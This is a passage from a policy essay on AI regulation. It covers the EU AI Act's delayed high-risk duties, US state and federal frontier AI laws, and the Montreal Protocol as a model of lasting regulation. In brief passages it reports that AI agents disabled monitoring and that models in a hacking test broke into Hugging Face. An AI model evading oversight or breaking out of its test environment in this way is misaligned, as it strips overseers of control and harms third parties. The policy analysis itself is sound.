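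The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems mainly because it wasn't ready. The Act requires makers of these systems to manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Technical standards are supposed to turn those duties into things a company can test, but the European standards bodies were late in writing them, and some countries were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says in its preamble that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected and that keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. The original proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), also stressed competitiveness, a growing worry in a region with few leading AI companies.

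The reasons for the delay are reasonable. Without it, a small company that makes hiring software would have had to guess what "accuracy" meant, pay consultants to help, and perhaps redo the work when the standard arrived. But people rejected for a job or a loan by a badly designed program must now wait at least another 16 months for the Act's protection. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of people's rights, and the EU's data-protection bodies raised concerns about postponing the high-risk rules.

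The postponement also put companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage to those that waited. Like the builders on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, a software company that expects lawmakers to postpone the duties again has a reason to put off compliance in 2027. The more companies do so, the stronger the case for another postponement will look.

Some effects of the delay will continue after the duties begin. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before then, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting them. A hiring tool first sold to private employers on December 1, 2027 could stay exempt for years, while a rival's tool launched two days later would have to comply. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, which may limit the damage because companies update most AI software often. This condition also gives companies a reason to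 avoid improvements that regulators would call significant.

The amendment also changed the content of some duties. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Machinery is now mostly covered by its own safety law instead of the Act, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law. Lawmakers justified the weaker training duty mainly by the burden on companies, especially small ones, and the machinery change by overlapping rules, neither of which concerns missing standards.

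### The nudification ban

The same amendment banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers were reacting to a problem that had become obvious after they passed the Act. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation of X under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, appeared on the platform.

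The ban covers apps built for the purpose, but a developer of a general image generator also breaks it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system and the developer hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide sales, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, December 2, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services.

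The ban is a good example of adaptation, since it went from public scandal to applicable law in under a year. It also weakens the excuse for postponing other duties. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comments until January 8, 2027, but lawmakers did not postpone the ban until they were finished. A ban on one kind of image is, however, much easier to follow without guidelines than a duty to make hiring software fair. The ban also carried little political risk, because hardly anyone will defend nudification apps in public.

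### Adaptation or failure to bind

The postponement mostly affects companies that build AI into hiring tools, credit scoring or medical devices. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got no extra time to assess systemic risks.

The Act has so far failed to bind makers of high-risk systems, except those that spent money preparing for the original deadline. Companies didn't have to break the law to avoid its duties, because the EU postponed the deadline before it arrived. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers learned how slowly standards bodies and governments work, but they didn't learn that hiring software was safer than they had thought. A delay long enough to finish the standards was a reasonable adaptation. The exemption for designs already on sale is harder to defend on those grounds, because it continues after the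 standards are ready.

The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the member states made those the fixed dates instead. Companies now know when to be ready, but the duties can't start sooner if the standards arrive early. Fixed dates also help enforcement, because many of the experts who write European standards work for the companies that will have to follow them, and under the Commission's version those companies could have gained time by letting the standards run late.

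Another postponement would need another law. The amendment instructs the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time. Its guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them is due by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. If that guidance is late, companies will be able to repeat the argument for delay that worked in 2026.

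## United States rules: a revoked order, state laws and federal bills

The United States began requiring frontier developers to report to the government about a year and a half before the European Union did, but the American requirements had ended by the time the European ones took effect in August 2025.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it would protect the weights and what its safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president demand information from industry. A company whose model did badly on the tests had to report the results but didn't have to delay releasing it.

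In January 2024 the administration announced it was compelling the first reports. It didn't publish them, so outsiders can't tell what companies disclosed or whether any company changed its plans. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports that September, but it hadn't finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Kolt and colleagues list the president's power to revoke the order among its mechanisms for adaptation. But a newly elected president revoked it because he had different views, not because anyone had learned in those fifteen months that the reports were useless or that the models were safe.

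Some effects of the order outlasted it. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress has never formally authorized the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a later administration could close it. A California law, and later federal bills, also reused the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

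The Trump administration later took up some of the same issues, issuing an order in June 2026 that asked developers for early access to their models. That month it also forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The suspension is among the heaviest burdens any government has placed on a frontier developer, and Congress had passed no AI safety law that called for it. The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so rivals couldn't easily tell whether they would be treated the same way. Developers can plan for a published rule much more easily than for an order like this.

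### What California and New York require

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, included outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after objections from the technology industry. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which dropped the audits, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener predicts that audits could return under the next governor.

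SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

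New York's RAISE Act changed a lot before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with California's law.

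| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Essentially the same companies |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
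| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Because of the revenue test, a laboratory that had spent $5 billion of investors' money on training but sold nothing would not have to publish a framework in either state, even if its models were as dangerous as any other developer's.

Illinois has since passed a frontier safety law too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach these state laws share as a response to a dilemma much like Collingridge's. California trusts companies to design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence and lets officials check it. Legislators are then supposed to use the evidence to write better laws.

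### How the law holds a company to its own text

A large developer in California must follow whatever its framework contains, and the attorney general can sue for a penalty if it doesn't. It also may not make materially false statements about its compliance. But it may change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The justification does not need an official's approval.

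Suppose a developer's framework bars it from releasing any model that fails a biosecurity test unless a particular filter is running. A valuable model fails the test before the filter is ready. Releasing the model anyway would break the law. But the developer could delete the rule on June 1, release the model on June 2 and publish the new framework, with its reasons for the change, by July 1. It would still need to publish a report on the model before the release, including a summary of its risk assessments, which would make the failed test harder to hide.

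California gives developers 30 days after a change to disclose it, so the public may learn that a safeguard has been removed only after the model is released. Requiring notice before any loosening of safeguards would have made this much harder.

SB 53 mainly stops developers from breaking promises quietly. If OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team had been part of such a framework, the company would have had to deliver it or publish a change and explain it. Employees who knew about a serious danger or a violation of the law would also have had legal protection, and SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. Only whistleblowers and the attorney general can sue under the law, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

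The penalty is small even for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. In the two-developer example, the penalty would rarely exceed the gain from going ahead. A court case would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over internal documents, which probably worries developers more than the fine.

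Vague wording in a safety framework makes a violation hard to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at cyberattacks, without safeguards its framework required for such models. OpenAI, which wrote the framework, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A court could disagree, but there is no public sign that California has fined OpenAI or anyone else under SB 53.

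### Whether enforceable promises get weaker

A company that can owe a penalty for breaking its framework has a reason to remove commitments from it. SB 53 limits this by listing subjects that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds and safeguards, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them.

Anthropic's response looks like evidence of this effect. Williams and Freund note that it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the general promise to pause from that policy. If the pause was never in the compliance framework, California could not have enforced it. OpenAI also has a separate document, from May, on Californian and European rules.

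One advantage of having two documents is that a company can keep its most ambitious goals in the one that nobody can sue over. With only one document, it might delete those goals to be safe. But readers have to check which document a promise is in before deciding how much to rely on it.

SB 53 is also an unlikely cause of Anthropic's retreat because Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the bill, although the rewrite came less than eight weeks after the law took effect. Several of the other companies that weakened their pause pledges also dropped their bans on military work, which SB 53 doesn't cover. Developers were evidently loosening promises whether or not anyone could enforce them, and competition explains both changes better than fear of a $1 million fine.

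So enforceability may make companies promise less, but it is too early to see how much. It may also affect which new commitments they make. Anthropic offered regular Risk Reports partly to make up for dropping the pause. Williams and Freund point out that these reports contain broadly the same information as the summaries that SB 53 already requires. The public gains something because Anthropic publishes its reports, while the summaries go to a state office, but the company would have had to do much of the work anyway.

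OpenAI and similar companies raised concerns about SB 53, and Wiener took their opposition as a sign that the legislation was "actually doing something". He may be right that it demands something of developers, though a company can also oppose a mild state law because it fears having to comply with fifty different ones.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The most serious state action against a frontier developer so far seems to rest on older law. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, and calls the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office had subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company still hasn't answered its detailed questions,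 the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either order could affect OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has ruled on the claims.

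SB 53 may not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face very well. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. That definition could fit better, but it has an exception for tests designed to elicit such behavior. OpenAI's models were in a test that prompted them to find advanced ways to break into systems, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applies.

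Federal drafts have had similar problems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a June 2026 draft would have counted incidents that harmed nobody but left out deception by a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, would let the Homeland Security Department order a powerful system slowed or shut down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The drafters seem to have expected the danger to start when a company releases a product, much as the EU's negotiators did when they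 exempted research.

Bonta's suit could lead other developers to publish less about the risks of their systems. He calls the attack foreseeable, partly because OpenAI itself had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also cites the company's reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that capable models are harder to supervise. It is reasonable to expect a company to act on a danger it has described, but other developers may conclude that candor helps the people who sue them. Mandatory reporting partly solves this problem, because companies can't choose to stay silent.

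### Attempts to override state law

For most of this period, the main threat to state AI laws came from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that "an executive order can't block states". Only Congress or a court can set aside a state law, and SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after the order.

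Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI law that would override state ones. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, persuaded partly by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on June 4, 2026. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how developers build models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use the models.

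Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills and put the frontier safety rules in a separate one, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. That bill narrowed the override to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 covers. Trahan's office acknowledged that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A Senate draft in September paired an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

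Anthropic also wanted a federal law that would override state laws. In June it had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", and in October its representatives were showing legislators a draft bill that would replace some state laws, including California's. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

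Elster quoted the remark that people in politics try to bind only others. Anthropic's draft would bind Anthropic and its rivals, but also the government, which had shut down Anthropic's models for three weeks in June. A court hearing protects a company from an official with a grudge, but the time it takes could be a problem if the danger is imminent.

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act on November 19. It would leave in place any state law that is at least as protective as the federal one. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. The earlier plan to override state laws had helped bring a Republican into the negotiations, so dropping it may make the bill harder to pass.

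### Three federal proposals

As of December 5, 2026, none of the three serious federal proposals on frontier AI was law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with the third, the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

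| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Not required | Required for advanced models | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release |
| Who evaluates the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Direct power to limit capability growth | No | No | Yes |
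| Republican backers | None formally | None | One |

Licensing and blocking powers differ mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. Under a licensing rule like the MONITOR Act's, an unapproved model stays unreleased. OpenAI's internal standard worked this way in September, when GPT-6.1 did not pass. Under a blocking power, the model is released unless officials act in time. Licensing is therefore much stronger when the regulator is slow or short of staff, but it then also delays safe models.

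Neither approval before release nor OpenAI's own release standard would have prevented the summer's break-ins. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to preventing them because its evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. Even that might be too late if the model escaped during the test. An evaluator who works on site is more likely to notice a badly secured test environment than one who receives a report afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would rely on government-licensed outside organizations.

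The three proposals also differ on who sets the standard. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a company with undemanding rules of its own could pass the audits, which is much the same weakness as in SB 53. The July version, however, would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would write the standards, and a developer couldn't escape one by editing its own framework.

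The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, could clearly have used such a rule. An advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict which capability will be dangerous, because courts look at harm that has already happened. Liability works less well for catastrophes that cost more than the company owns. The company couldn't pay for all the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent them.

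Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of development. It would let CAISI require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on development inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on the first day of its new session, in January 2027, its limits could begin in July 2028. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams in early 2027. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but until the rest of the act took effect, the government would have to use this most drastic power in place of the ordinary ones.

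The federal bills are unlikely to become law quickly. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax" and resists anything that might slow the industry. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would normally need four Republican senators to get a bill to a vote, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

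## The Montreal Protocol, a control plan that lasted

The Montreal Protocol shows what happens to a plan over several decades. AI plans are too new to show this, since OpenAI's Charter is only eight years old and most others are younger. Governments signed the Protocol in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it has restricted the chemical industry ever since. It also encouraged the use of new chemicals that later needed their own treaty.

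### A stable gas and a modest first cut

Manufacturers began using CFCs in refrigerators in the 1930s, and later in aerosol sprays and foam. CFCs don't burn, aren't very toxic and hardly react with anything. This stability also makes them dangerous, because they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, clouds that form in extreme cold speed up the process over Antarctica. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts.

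The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned most CFC sprays four years later. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. When governments signed the Protocol in September 1987, researchers still hadn't established that CFCs caused this "ozone hole".

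The first version of the protocol was mild. Richer countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply. These cuts could not have repaired the ozone layer, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Suppose the air holds 2,000 units of a gas and 2% of it breaks down each year, which is 40 units at first. If factories halve their emissions from 100 units a year to 50, the air still gains 10 units a year at first, and the total keeps rising towards 2,500.

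### How governments tightened the treaty

The drafters expected to revise these cuts. The treaty requires governments to review the controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. As evidence of ozone damage grew and substitutes improved, governments turned the cuts into a phase-out.

| Meeting | CFC rule for richer countries | What else changed |
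|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Cut by half from 1998 | Freeze on three halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | Phase out by 2000 | More chemicals, and a fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase out by 1996 | Limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first replacements for CFCs |
| Montreal, 1997 | Unchanged | Licenses for imports and exports |
| Kigali, 2016 | Unchanged | Limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the next replacements |

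Governments can revise the treaty in two ways. They can use an "adjustment" to speed up cuts to a chemical the treaty already covers, and it binds every member after a few months, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, as LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* explains.

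The Montreal Protocol is a form of adaptive governance with more structure than most AI rules have. Like the AI frameworks that Kolt and colleagues studied, it doesn't specify what information should lead to a change, but it does specify when members must review the evidence and who must prepare it.

The treaty also has an escape clause. A country can ask to keep using a banned chemical for an essential purpose, and such exemptions kept CFC asthma inhalers in use for years. The member governments decide each request together, with advice from a technical panel. Under Anthropic's old policy, by contrast, Anthropic itself would have decided whether its escape clause applied.

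### The cost of staying outside

A country that refused to join could have kept making CFCs cheaply while its competitors paid for substitutes. The Protocol therefore bans members from importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. It also restricts exports to non-members and trade with them in products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. Under the Ozone Secretariat's text of the trade rules, a member that hasn't accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical, so a country can't escape the restrictions by joining and then rejecting later amendments. Non-members that can show they follow the rules anyway are exempt.

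Trade restrictions on non-members become more effective as a treaty gains members. Suppose a country gains 10 units a year by staying outside but loses 1 unit of trade for each member. With five members, it still gains 5 units by staying out. With fifteen, it loses 5, so it does better to join. The example of two AI developers considering a pause has no penalty that grows in this way.

A fund set up in 1990 gave poorer countries another reason to join. It pays for converting factories and training technicians to use the new gases. Every country has now ratified the original treaty.

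### Why DuPont changed sides

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter. DuPont had argued for years that the science was too uncertain to justify strict rules, but in 1986 it came out in favor of international limits. In March 1988, days after a scientific review reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

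Part of the explanation is probably that the evidence persuaded people inside DuPont. NOAA (2022), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, says atmospheric scientist Mack McFarland joined the company in 1983 to help it interpret the research.

But DuPont also had commercial reasons. American producers expected new rules at home, and a treaty would restrict their European and Japanese rivals too. DuPont knew how to make substitutes, but they cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. A ban would create a market that DuPont was well placed to supply. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so misjudging the substitutes wouldn't have ruined it. Historians disagree about how much each reason mattered.

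This raises doubt about whether the plan bound anyone. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made most of their late-1980s cuts without a treaty. That may be true of the first few years, when the targets were easy, but it is less convincing for the full phase-out, which reached dozens of countries that had shown little interest in the problem. The best evidence that the ban constrained producers is that some factories broke it much later.

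### The factories that went back to CFC-11

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, since 2006. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported in *Nature* that emissions had nevertheless risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes a year, after 2012. The amount in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast as before. The team ruled out some innocent explanations, such as old buildings releasing the gas from their insulation faster than expected, and concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 in eastern Asia.

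That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam makers in China had openly told its investigators they were using CFC-11, because it was cheaper. The next year, a second scientific team studied measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which recorded spikes in the gas whenever the wind had passed over eastern China. By combining these measurements with weather models, the researchers traced at least 40% to 60% of the global rise to that region, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

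Chinese authorities inspected foam companies, seized illegal CFC-11 and closed some plants. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise. The other governments didn't formally punish China.

The main evidence of the illegal release came from air samples and instruments on the ground, and it took about five years for anyone to publish the finding. *A 36-year-old treaty is slowing the Arctic meltdown* (Fickling, 2023) overstates both the speed and the role of satellites when it says that satellites quickly identified the release. Some of the illegal gas is still in foam and will leak out slowly. Montzka, quoted in South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*, said nobody knows how much, but that a large amount could delay the ozone layer's recovery by a few more years.

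Still, the Montreal Protocol is an example of a plan that binds. Some companies went back to the cheaper chemical when enforcement lapsed and stopped when it resumed. It also mattered that researchers could detect cheating without the cheater's cooperation, because the official production figures looked fine.

### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

Industry replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with HFCs, which do almost none. But many HFCs warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and their use grew as air conditioners spread. Fickling cites a 2017 estimate that emissions of this family of gases could rise from the equivalent of 700 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2005 to 3.7 billion in 2050, about a tenth of today's carbon dioxide emissions.

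HFCs are the usual example of how the Protocol created a new problem, but scientists knew early on that HFCs trapped heat. People underestimated how much of them the world would use. NOAA credits McFarland, a DuPont scientist, with being the first to describe how important future HFC emissions would be.

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the Protocol in 2009, as The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) recounts. Governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. It phases down HFCs but allows some use to continue. India, for example, must freeze its use in 2028, make a first cut of 10% in 2032, 23 years after the proposal, and reach a cut of 85% in 2047. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

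Some of the newer refrigerants replacing HFCs may cause trouble too, because they break down into a very persistent acid that many scientists class among the PFAS, or "forever chemicals". Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that experts at a November 2025 meeting noted that nearly a third of the gases the Protocol controls can be classed as PFAS themselves.

### An exemption based on a bad forecast

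The Protocol's worst failure of foresight may be a less famous one, its exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, or raw materials for making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that the exemption was based on the assumptions that only 0.5% of the material would escape and that production would decline.

Both assumptions were wrong. According to Refindustry, a trade publication that summarizes the study, about 3.6% of feedstock typically escapes, and feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Together, these figures put today's emissions at roughly 19 times what someone in 2000 would have predicted by assuming a 0.5% leak and no growth. Some feedstocks are used to make HFCs and their successors, so the substitutes adopted under the treaty contribute to these emissions.

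The study projects that ozone at middle latitudes will recover in 2073 if nothing changes, or in 2066 if factories cut their leaks to the assumed 0.5%. Governments have known about the problem for some time, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that they couldn't agree on what to do when they discussed feedstocks in November 2025. Regular reviews make it likely that somebody will notice a mistaken assumption, but they don't make governments willing to correct it.

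### The ozone layer in 2026

According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), gives recovery dates from the last full scientific assessment, in 2022. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The feedstock study's dates for middle latitudes are much later, probably because they track the harmful chemicals instead of the ozone itself. The study's seven-year delay is therefore more informative than its 2073 date.

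The 2026 ozone hole, which reached 10.5 million square miles, was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. Scientists attribute its size mainly to unusually strong polar winds, which trapped cold air over Antarctica. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, as saying the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty restricts had stayed at their 2000 peak.

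The treaty's finances look less healthy. Poorer countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027 to 2029, according to estimates reported in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November governments agreed on $695 million, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years. Almost half of the new sum is left over from before. The Ozone Secretariat calls this amount adequate.

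The same meeting discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product. Measurements show more of it in the air than countries' reports account for, much as they once did for CFC-11. Governments asked for more analysis and encouraged each other to share data voluntarily, but they couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

### What this does to the case against steering

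The Protocol supports the sceptics' premise that big plans have effects their makers don't expect, but it is much harder to reconcile with the premise that the unforeseen harm outweighs the good. Fickling cites an estimate that, without the treaty, the United States alone would have had 443 million more skin cancer cases by 2100, 2.3 million of them fatal.

The treaty has clearly helped the climate overall, despite the damage done by the replacements, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too. IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, reports estimates that the original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050 and the Kigali Amendment another 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100. Counting only the warming from HFCs would mean comparing the treaty with an imaginary world in which people gave up CFCs without replacing them.

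The HFC case also casts doubt on the premise that corrections come too late. The correction was slow, and some warming had already happened. But governments added HFCs to a treaty that already had members, a fund, trade rules and scientific panels. Building all that from nothing would have taken far longer.

### Kyoto, with the same gases and weaker tools

HFCs also show how much those tools matter, because the Kyoto Protocol had covered them since 1997. That treaty required richer countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008 to 2012. China and India had no targets. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, which was far above its target, gave notice in 2011 that it was leaving. Countries that stayed out or left faced no trade ban.

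The countries that remained all met their targets on paper, some by buying credits. But Russia and Ukraine did so largely because their industries had collapsed before anyone signed the treaty. Downs and colleagues distrusted this kind of good compliance record. Factories in poorer countries could also earn so much from credits for destroying HFC-23 that some appear to have produced more of it in order to destroy it.

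The later Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. The United States left it in January 2026, and the climate summit that November ended without an agreed political decision, according to the Hindustan Times article *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*.

Better treaty design might have helped Kyoto, but probably not enough. As Fickling points out, a few industries use these fluorine gases for particular purposes, whereas the whole economy depends on fossil fuels.

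### Comparisons with AI

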